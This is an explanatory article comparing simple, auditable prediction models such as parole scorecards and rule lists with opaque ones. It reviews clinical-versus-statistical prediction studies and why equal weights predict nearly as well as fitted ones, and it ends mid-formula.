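# When simple, auditable models should replace opaque ones in high-stakes decisions

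## What makes a model simple, auditable or opaque

A prediction model is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person and returns a number, usually the chance of an event such as a new arrest, a missed loan payment or a stroke. The first such rules, from the 1920s, were short lists of points for parole cases that a clerk could add up. Banks and hospitals now use prediction models too. Many newer models consist of thousands or millions of numbers, and some owners keep theirs secret. Statisticians, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether anyone should use models like these to make decisions about liberty, health or money when a short public rule might be good enough.

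Suppose a parole board is considering a man of 23 with three past arrests, one of them for breaking a local ordinance. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give a five-line card for such files, which their software built from 22,530 records. Two or more past arrests add a point, and five or more add another. An arrest under a local ordinance adds a point, and so does release between the ages of 18 and 24. Release at 40 or later takes a point away. The man gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. A formula then turns points into the chance of an arrest within three years of release:

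risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(points + c))

Here c is a constant specific to the card. The card lists the resulting percentages under the points, so nobody has to calculate them. Each extra point multiplies the odds (the chance of arrest divided by the chance of no arrest) by about 2.7, which raises a 50 per cent chance of arrest to 73 per cent.

Suppose the ordinance arrest belongs to another man with the same name. A reviewer can strike it out and redo the sum. Two arrests remain, so the first line still counts, but the ordinance line drops out and the total falls to 2. The reviewer can also see that no line covers the man's conduct in prison or whether he has a job to go to, so a board that cares about those things knows it has to weigh them separately.

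A boosted-tree model would instead score the same file by adding up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions (under 25? more than three arrests?) that ends in a number. For this man the total might come to 71 per cent. A reviewer who has the software can delete the ordinance arrest, run the model again and note the new figure, and can also read any single tree. But the arrest may matter in 300 of the trees, together with age in some and with other facts in the rest, so the reviewer cannot learn from reading them how much the arrest counts in general. A second method can then produce a post hoc explanation, which is an approximate account separate from the model itself.

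### The main families

A predictor is a recorded fact that a model uses, and the outcome is the recorded event it is meant to predict. The outcome on the parole card is an arrest, which is not the same as a crime, because some offenders are never arrested and some people who are arrested have done nothing. Files like this one are tabular data, with one row per person and one named column per fact, unlike images, sound or free text. The model families below all work on tabular data.

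| Family | How it turns predictors into a score |
|---|---|
| Linear formula | Multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results; logistic regression then converts the sum into a chance between 0 and 1. |
| Scorecard | Gives a whole number of points for each condition that holds and adds them up. |
| Rule list | Runs through if-then rules from the top and returns the answer of the first one that applies. |
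| Additive model | Reads a value off a separate curve for each predictor, sometimes also off a chart for a pair of predictors, and adds the values. |
| Boosted trees | Adds up the numbers at the ends of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. |
| Neural network | Passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums, bending each sum with a simple curve before the next layer. |
| Tabular foundation model | Takes the new case together with a table of past cases and their outcomes, and produces a prediction from both in one pass through a large neural network. |

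A whole rule list can fit in a few lines. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It checks its rules in order, predicting an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. If arrests count as prior offences, a man of 23 with three past arrests, one of them for an ordinance violation, meets the second rule, so the list predicts an arrest. Without the ordinance arrest he has two, and the prediction is the same.

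The tabular foundation model is the newest family and the least like the others. Ordinarily, an analyst fits a model to past cases, and the model can then make predictions without them. A foundation model is trained beforehand on other tables and, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes, receives the past cases as context each time it predicts. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduces a current example, which has 220 million learned numbers and accepts up to a million rows of past cases. An outsider would need both the network and the past cases to recompute one of its scores.

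### Following the whole and following the parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two things people can mean when they call a model understandable. One is that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The other is only that each weight, question or curve makes sense by itself, even if nobody could keep all of them in mind at once.

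A model's family does not determine whether it is simple, auditable or opaque. No parole board could work through a linear formula with 5,000 predictors, even though it has the same form as one with five. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Trees are hard to classify because a tree six questions deep can have 64 endings, while any one file passes through only six questions. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limit their ordinary decision trees to a depth of at most six so that a person can follow them whole. They class linear formulas and additive models as ones a person can follow in parts.

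A reader can follow each part of a model and still misinterpret it. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who looked only at a positive weight might wrongly conclude that the vaccine gives people flu.

A model is simple if it is small enough for a person to read in full and work out its output by hand or from a few charts. The parole card easily meets this definition. An additive model with half a dozen curves also meets it, but one with 200 curves is too large, even if each curve is clear.

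### Complexity and secrecy

Whether a model is simple depends only on the model, while whether it is auditable depends on whether outsiders can see the whole rule, recompute any decision and trace an error to its source. If the parole board kept the five-line card secret, the card would still be simple, but prisoners could no longer audit it.

A model is opaque when outsiders cannot follow it, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin gives COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, as an example of a model that is opaque only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. Rudin infers from the documentation that people could read the formula if the owner published it. But few outsiders have seen it, and a sum over COMPAS's 130-odd inputs would be hard to call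 simple.

A model that needs many inputs is more exposed to data-entry errors, even if its formula is simple. Rudin supposes that people filling in the forms get one entry in a hundred wrong. At that rate, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with the three entries used by the parole card. A prisoner who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether a mistake in his form changed the result.

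When a model is complicated but public, Rudin notes in an appendix, outsiders at least know which variables it uses and can try to analyze its parts. TabPFN-3.5 is roughly in this position. Prior Labs has released the core network, so people can run and probe it, though nobody can understand it by reading its 220 million numbers. With a secret model, outsiders may not even be able to submit a test case. Owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it complicated, because competitors could easily reconstruct a short formula from its outputs.

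Jenna Burrell's earlier list of sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises, adds the reader's lack of technical training. This obstacle varies with the reader, and a scorecard reduces it because using one requires only addition.

According to Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), owners usually defend secrecy by arguing that competitors would copy the model and that the people it scores would game it. The worry about gaming has some basis, since Lipton notes that American borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Rudin replies that a score people can game is probably badly designed, since improving one's credit score ought to mean becoming a better credit risk. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both worries are sometimes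 genuine, but they would not take an owner's word for it, because secrecy also hides careless or self-serving design. They add that whoever chooses the algorithm also decides how hard it will be to understand.

A model can also be partly disclosed. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a method for owners who want to keep their simple models private. It gives each person a reason that is exactly true of the model, while revealing as little as possible about the rest. An applicant would learn why the model turned her down, but she could not audit the model because she would see only the part that covers cases like hers.

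### Auditable does not mean correct or fair

Rudin describes a parole scorecard, drawn up by Ernest Burgess in 1928, that raised a man's predicted risk if he was a "recent immigrant". The rule wasn't just, even though anyone could read it.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, is a current example of the same gap. Its formula was still secret in 2022, officially to prevent manipulation, as Basic Thinking (2022) reported. The old method used about 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* In March 2026 the bureau introduced a score with twelve published criteria, and it says people can add up the points themselves to get a total between 100 and 999. For payment defaults, SCHUFA lists 264 points for a clean record and 100 for a default just settled, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after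 two. Someone who settled a default two years ago can therefore see that it still lowers their score by 112 points.

People still complained about the new score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects cases from March to May 2026. Some objected to losing points for moving house, for switching to a cheaper bank account or for not having had a credit card for many years. One man with no debts and more than 300,000 euros available had a score of 695. Others could not get SCHUFA to tell them which factors had lowered their rating. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are. But someone who asks "What has my flat to do with my finances?" is objecting to a particular line of the rule, which is much easier to do when people can see that line.

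Publishing a rule also helps only if the decision-maker uses it. SCHUFA says it has so far moved about 25 per cent of the companies that bought its older industry scores to its new score, so an applicant who adds up the twelve numbers may be checking a score that the lender did not use.

### Testing on unseen cases

Someone reading a rule can't tell how often it is right without comparing its scores with what happened in cases that played no part in building the model. A program that memorised 1,000 old files would get all 1,000 outcomes right but could not predict the outcome of a new one. Ustun and Rudin therefore use five-fold cross-validation. They split their records into five parts of about 4,500 each, build a card on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test.

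One common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. If two people who were later arrested have scores of 3 and 1, and three who were not have scores of 2, 0 and 0, there are six pairs to compare. The person with 3 points outranks all three of the others and the person with 1 point outranks two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The parole card has an AUC of 0.701 on the records that Ustun and Rudin built it from and 0.697 on average across the held-out parts, so it has memorised very little. But the held-out parts come from the same data set, and the AUC could be different in another state or a later decade.

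The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people by risk, so doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged, even though the higher figures could alarm a parole board. Calibration measures how closely the estimates match actual rates. Among people given a risk of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent should turn out to have the outcome. Suppose a model gives 60 people a risk of 30 per cent, and the police arrest 18 of them, or 30 per cent. It gives another 40 people a risk of 60 per cent, and the police arrest 28 of them, or 70 per cent. The gap is zero for the first group and ten percentage points for the second, so the average calibration error, weighted by group size, is four points.

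A tester needs to check both calibration and AUC, because a useless model can be well calibrated. In one of Ustun and Rudin's trials, on telemarketing data, crude rounding removed every predictor and left a scorecard that gave everybody the same predicted probability, 11.9 per cent. The true rate was 11.3 per cent, so the calibration error was only 0.6 points, the lowest of any method on the training data. But the AUC was 0.5, which is no better than chance.

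A tester can compute both figures from the scores and the outcomes without reading the model, as easily for a model of 220 million secret numbers as for one of five public lines. Lipton suggests that if people still ask to understand a model that has passed its tests, they must want something the tests don't measure.

Being able to check a model matters most in high-stakes decisions, which can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income or rights. In a December 2023 ruling that vzbv cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The person then has the right to a human review and to contest the result, which is hard to do without knowing how the score was produced. Using a model that the people affected can't check therefore needs justification when the stakes are high.

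## Studies that set formulas against experts

Parole boards, hospitals and universities made high-stakes decisions long before they had statistical models, so the first comparison for a formula is with the people already making those decisions. Psychologists call this comparison clinical versus statistical prediction. "Clinical" covers anyone who weighs a case in their head, including doctors, loan officers and admissions committees.

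A typical study takes files on dozens or hundreds of people and turns the facts in them into numbers. Experts study each file and predict what will happen, a formula is used to make predictions from the same numbers, and the researcher compares both sets of predictions with what happened. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) repeats the ground rules that the psychologist Paul Meehl set for such studies. The experts and the formula should have the same facts, and chance patterns in the cases used to build the formula should not count toward its accuracy.

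Many studies break the rule that experts and formulas should get the same information, nearly always by giving the experts more. Grove and Meehl (1996) collected 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In most of them, the experts had all the information the formula used, plus additional information. The formula never used more information than the experts had.

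Dawes and colleagues describe one such study, of parole decisions in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer met each prisoner who was up for parole, rated his prospects and made a recommendation, which the board followed in all but one of 743 cases. J. S. Carroll and four colleagues followed the released men for a year, and about a quarter failed, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation with failure above 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22, which is also poor. Among men convicted of new offences, the interviewers' ratings of violence correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, while a record of whether the man had used heroin correlated 0.45.

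The interviewers' defenders could reply that nobody saw how the men they turned down would have behaved. Comparisons of complex models with judges on bail have the same gap. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this objection as speculation. The board released 85 per cent of the men, so the unobserved group is small, but it presumably includes the men who worried the interviewers most.

### The first parole formula

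The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is Ernest Burgess's parole study of 1928. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how Burgess built his formula. Burgess sorted the records of 1,000 parolees from each of three Illinois institutions under 21 headings, such as offence, age and previous work. At Joliet prison, 28.4 per cent of the men violated parole. Men with a regular work record (12.2 per cent) and men who had worked irregularly (24.3 per cent) got a point because their groups had lower violation rates than the prison as a whole. Casual workers (30.3 per cent) and men who had never worked (44.4 per cent) got none. Burgess did the same for the other 20 headings and added up the points. One of the 68 Joliet men with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

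Two prison psychiatrists had also sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. Published accounts disagree about how well the formula did against them. In Meehl's 1954 figures, given in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula was worse than the psychiatrists at predicting success and better at predicting failure. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that it matched or beat both psychiatrists on both counts. The Joliet table supports either account, depending on how many points the formula requires to predict success.

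| Who predicts | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Formula, pass mark of 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Formula, pass mark of 10 points | 86% | 51% |

With a pass mark of ten, the formula predicts failure for 397 of the 1,000 men, but about half of those 397 succeed. Lowering the pass mark to seven reduces the number of predicted failures to 110. To judge which pass mark is better, a parole board would first have to decide whether wrongly predicting failure is worse than wrongly predicting success.

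The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Burgess awarded points using the same men he then scored, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl consider this effect negligible with so many cases, though they think expert opinion decided which facts counted in a man's favour. The psychiatrists could class a man as doubtful, and nobody knows how often they did. Even so, the first psychiatrist's warnings were right only 30 per cent of the time. If his men were like the Joliet group as a whole, he could have done nearly as well by picking names at random.

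Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covered 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula roughly matched or beat the experts. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were faulty. In one study, Theodore Sarbin had a clerk predict the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota from their school rank and one aptitude test. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had those two numbers plus personality tests, other aptitude tests and an interview with each student. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with actual grades and the clerk's 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, a gap that Meehl did not count as significant at the time.

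Meehl was cautious about how far to generalise. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from serious mental illness. He also knew little about the experts' skill, and only five studies gave separate results for each expert.

### Formulas that imitate an expert

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting, at admission, how graduate students would later be rated. In 1969, staff in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 graduate students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's scores correlated 0.19 with those ratings. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. Unit weighting, which puts the three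 measures on one scale and adds them equally, reached 0.48, because changing the weights changes a ranking little.

The committee's correlation of 0.19 is imprecise. Its rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use the scores of only 23 of the 111 students. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the results of both formulas. All the students had also been admitted, so the committee's scores varied less than they would have across all applicants, which usually lowers a correlation. The Oregon data alone can't show that the committee predicted worse than the formulas. Dawes also reports four other studies, and in each of them fitted or equal weights beat the average judge too.

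| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
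| Made-up values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The judges in the two grades studies were graduate students rather than professionals, and the ellipse study was a laboratory exercise in which the experimenters assigned the values by formula. Only the studies in the top row and the Oregon admissions row tested experts on something like their ordinary work.

To build an imitation, a researcher fits a linear formula to predict the ratings an expert has already given, without using the outcomes. The formula then rates people in the expert's place. Although the imitations are based only on the experts' ratings, they do better on average than the experts in every row of the table.

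To see how this can happen, split the expert's rating into the part that the formula reproduces and a remainder. If the remainder has nothing to do with the outcome, then, with everything measured as a correlation,

expert's accuracy = imitation's accuracy × agreement between expert and imitation

Suppose a formula that imitates an expert correlates 0.50 with outcomes and 0.80 with the expert's ratings. If the part of the ratings that the formula doesn't capture is unrelated to outcomes, the expert's own ratings correlate 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with outcomes. That part contains the expert's inconsistencies, such as marking a file down because the one before it was unusually good. It also contains any real insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum, so an expert with enough such insight would beat the formula. Dawes and colleagues report that researchers who separate out this part consistently find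 it unrelated to accuracy.

Lewis Goldberg tested formulas that imitated the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. The imitations were more accurate than 26 of the 29 psychologists. Only five psychologists did better than a formula that weighted the scores equally, and none did better than one fitted to the actual diagnoses.

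Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested whether an imitation captures the expert's wisdom. For each problem, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, keeping only the direction of each fact, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. The random weights did about as well as the imitations, and better at Oregon. The imitations apparently captured little of the experts' judgment beyond which way each fact points.

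Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and the formulas imitating them 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their own imitations. But when Goldberg rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the imitations beat their officers. Because the result depended on how the data were prepared, it doesn't support either side much. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly and beat 31 of the 43 officers, though Dawes chose that ratio after the results were known.

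### Counting wins, ties and losses

In the 1990s, Grove and Meehl looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour. Their 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons, so they took the median difference within each study. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 per cent correct. In the full paper, which Grove published with four colleagues in 2000, the formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in 65.

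The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had no obvious feature in common that might identify a field where experts do better. Training and experience also made little difference to how experts fared against the formula. Grove and Meehl suggest that chance and the experts' extra information explain the eight exceptions.

Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should count for the formula because it costs less. Meehl estimated that reaching a decision through a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason for a clinic to use a formula, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. Ties were the most common result, and the count probably understates them. Grove and Meehl left out studies that reported only "no significant difference" without accuracy figures, and those would mostly have been ties.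 The experts' extra facts, however, bias the count in the experts' favor.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second review in 2006, limited to statistical formulas. Recht reports that 52 per cent of their 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. Both teams could draw on many of the same older studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent sets of experiments would be.

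Experts did much better in a more recent medical review. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 studies that compared doctors' forecasts of how patients would fare with forecasts from models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of the 124 comparisons drawn from 29 of the studies, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the model and 35 favoured the doctor.

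One possible reason is that doctors often examine the patient. Dawes and colleagues had already noticed that in the medical studies they knew of where experts did better than formulas, the experts had more information. In 1989, for example, an intensive care specialist who had taken histories and examined the patients, as well as reading the laboratory results, predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a points score for how ill a patient is. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgment.

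Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. A doctor's forecast can also change the outcome, because a patient who looks likely to deteriorate gets more attention. The review therefore can't establish that doctors rank patients as well as models do, but it is a good reason not to assume that the lopsided count from 2000 applies to hospital prognosis.

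The models were better calibrated than the experts in the four studies that measured calibration for both. If a hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, a doctor who estimates a patient's 10 per cent risk at 30 per cent will treat that patient unnecessarily.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for letting experts overrule a formula. As Recht retells it, a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the injury would be right to ignore the table, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

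Meehl accepted that experts might notice relevant facts that a statistical table left out. But he wanted someone to record how often experts were right when they called a case an exception, and to ignore their exceptions if the table did better in those cases.

Casually overruling a formula that is usually right tends to make decisions less accurate. Suppose a formula that answers yes or no is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses it in 20. If those 20 are no different from the rest, the expert turns 14 correct answers into mistakes and corrects six, so the total falls from 70 to 62. Overruling raises the total only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert reverses, well above its usual 30 per cent. A broken leg is easily strong enough evidence to justify a reversal, but a vague feeling about a prisoner's attitude may not be.

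In a few studies, researchers have shown people a formula's answer and let them change it. In Melton's study, counsellors predicting new students' grades tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. Goldberg got the same result with experts diagnosing psychosis. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won an award, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Always following the rule would have produced 14 correct answers. Baseball experts and people who knew less about the game both averaged fewer, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues admit that these tests cover only a few settings.

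Dawes also searched Oregon's admissions files for exceptions that a formula would miss. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55 per cent of the applicants the committee had rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he included some from below it who seemed to have other strengths. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. This shows that the committee agreed with the cut-off, but not that the rejected applicants would have done badly.

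Illinois had meanwhile combined the two methods. The state started using parole tables in 1933, but its board also read a psychiatrist's report and heard the prisoner. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned against using the tables "too mechanically". At one institution, violations were 18.8 per cent below what the table predicted, even after allowing for the board's preference for low-risk men. The board may have spotted something the table missed, but the figures can't show this, because parole supervision had improved over the same years and Burgess gave it part of the credit.

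The case for overruling a formula is strongest when the expert has a solid fact that the formula omits. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended weighting the model and the manager equally because managers had information the model lacked. Dawes and colleagues themselves advise turning such facts into new predictors, which works for facts that recur but not for rare events that no one thought to include.

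### Does scoring by averages decide the winner?

Recht argues that these studies were biased toward formulas from the start, because statistical methods win almost by definition when people judge predictions by their average success.

Take 100 prisoners whose files contain identical coded facts, and suppose the police later arrest 30 of them. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened (1 for an arrest, 0 for none), with lower scores being better. If everyone gets the same forecast p, the average score is

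0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

This is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.21. Recht shows that the same reasoning works for any scoring rule fixed in advance. If the population is split into groups whose members share identical facts, the best forecast for each group depends only on the scoring rule and the group's arrest rate. If the future resembles the past, a table of past rates will come close to that forecast.

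Suppose an expert reads the same 100 files and gives half the men a 10 per cent risk and the other half 50 per cent. If the two halves don't really differ, the expert's average score is 0.25, worse than the table's. But if the expert has met the men and correctly picked out 50 with a true rate of 10 per cent and 50 with a true rate of 50 per cent, the same forecasts score 0.17, better than the table's.

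Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee that a formula will beat experts who have extra facts, as they did in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl counted. When the formula won those studies, it was because the experts made poor use of what they knew, which only an experiment could have revealed. Recht's proof also concerns the best possible table, whereas a real formula may rest on too few cases or on old ones. Recht warns that medical risk scores go out of date within years but can stay in use for decades.

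A stronger objection is that averages leave out much of what matters to the person concerned. Grove and Meehl give the usual reply, in which a patient asks how often an operation works and the doctor says that statistics are irrelevant because every patient is unique. Nobody would accept that answer, and Grove and Meehl are right that the odds matter even to someone who will have the operation only once. But the patient may also care about pain, or about being home for a daughter's wedding, and a formula that predicts survival doesn't account for either. The studies show whether formulas or experts predict the recorded outcome better, but someone still has to decide whether that outcome is the right basis for the decision.

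### What the experts supplied

The formulas in these studies depended heavily on experts. The clearest example is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from 193 patients, rated each slide on nine features they considered important, and then rated overall severity. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each one had lived. Dawes reports that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and that some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly.

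The pathologists had found real information on the slides but could not combine it. Dawes concludes that people in general are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. The formula still needed the pathologists' ratings as its inputs.

An earlier study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia had a similar result. Wittman's 1941 scale combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, some of them speculative, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Going by the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81 per cent of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 per cent. The staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which should have helped their predictions.

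The coding of a formula's inputs can also be unreliable. One of Burgess's 21 headings was "social type", with overlapping labels such as hobo, drunkard and ne'er-do-well. Vold doubted that a second person could have classified 1,000 men in the same way. Anyone could check the addition in such a formula, but a prisoner given the wrong label would have to dispute it with the person who chose it.

Reducing a case to coded facts may also put experts at a disadvantage. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook, raises the possibility that experts don't know which facts they rely on. If so, a form built from the facts they name could omit the ones that help them most. This objection is weaker for studies in which the experts met the person, such as those of Sarbin's counsellors and the Pennsylvania interviewers, who still did no better than a formula.

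The studies also cover only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a man will violate parole or a firm will go bankrupt. Recht notes that Meehl thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions. A parole board that knows a man's risk still has to work out where he should live, what help he needs and what to do if his job falls through. These questions have no short list of answers to score, so the studies never tested whether a formula could answer them.

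## Why crude weights predict almost as well as fitted ones

At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of three measures predicted students' later ratings better than a formula with weights fitted to past students. Even random weights predicted them better than the admissions committee did. A few lines of algebra explain most of these results and show when crude weights fail.

Before adding predictors up, an analyst has to standardise them by subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. The raw totals are 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly count. If the averages are 650 and 3.5 and the standard deviations are 75 and 0.25, the first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the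 test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second is 0.4 above average on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a higher total of 1.2.

### The accuracy of an equally weighted sum

Take M standardised predictors, each pointing so that higher values go with a higher outcome, and standardise the outcome too. The covariance of the sum with the outcome (how far the two move together) is then just the predictors' separate correlations with the outcome, c₁ to c_M, added up. The variance of the sum is M, one unit for each predictor, plus M(M − 1) times r, the average correlation between predictors. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the formula that Dawes derives in a footnote:

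correlation of the sum with the outcome = (c₁ + … + c_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r)

Suppose test scores correlate 0.4 with later staff ratings, grades 0.3 and reference letters 0.2, and each pair of predictors correlates 0.3. If the predictors are standardized and equally weighted, the correlation between their sum and the ratings is the total of the three individual correlations, 0.9, divided by the standard deviation of the sum, √(3 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.19, which gives 0.411.

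The best weights for these numbers are 0.330 for test scores, 0.188 for grades and 0.045 for letters. The test counts more than seven times as much as the letters, yet these weights raise the correlation only to 0.444. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that a formula explains, so the best weights explain 19.7 per cent and equal weights explain 16.9 per cent.

### The flat maximum

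If one committee counts grades double and another counts test scores double, they rank applicants by X + 2Y and 2X + Y, where X is the test score and Y the grades. When X and Y are uncorrelated, the two sums have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate 4/5, or 0.80. This example is from Dawes. If a third committee counted both equally, its sum would correlate 0.95 with each of the other two. If X and Y correlate 0.3, the first two committees' sums correlate 0.89.

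Dawes calls this insensitivity a "flat maximum" because, on a graph of accuracy against the weights, the curve is nearly level around its peak. Wainer (1976) explains in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that this happens because the loss in explained variation depends on the square of the error in the weights. If the best weight for a single predictor is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1 reduces explained variation by at most one percentage point. In the admissions example, predictions from weights halfway between the equal and the best ones correlate 0.436 with the ratings, which recovers three quarters of the explained variation lost by using equal weights.

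Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out in 1975 how badly equal weights can do. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives their formula for the lowest possible correlation between the equally weighted sum and the best one, when every pair of predictors correlates r:

lowest correlation = √((1 + (M − 1)r) / M)

This worst case arises when one predictor should get all the weight. For the three admissions measures, the minimum is 0.73 and the actual figure is 0.92. With ten predictors the minimum drops to 0.61, or to 0.32 if the ten are unrelated to each other. The formula assumes that no predictor should have a negative weight.

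Wainer tried to turn the general point into a theorem for M unrelated predictors whose best weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He claimed that giving each predictor a weight of 0.5 would reduce the explained share of the outcome's variation by less than M/96 on average. The correct average is M/48, twice as much, because he integrated the squared errors without dividing by the interval's width of 0.5.

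A more serious problem is that no more than three predictors can meet the theorem's conditions. Rozeboom (1979) proved this in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, after J. E. Laughlin published a correction in 1978. When predictors are unrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of variation they explain. If the weights average 0.5, their squares average more than 0.25, so four predictors would explain more than 100 per cent of the variation. Even two would explain over half, which is more than any formula for patients or students in Dawes's table did.

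Rozeboom rescued a more modest version. The squared correlation between a weighted and an unweighted sum is roughly

1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

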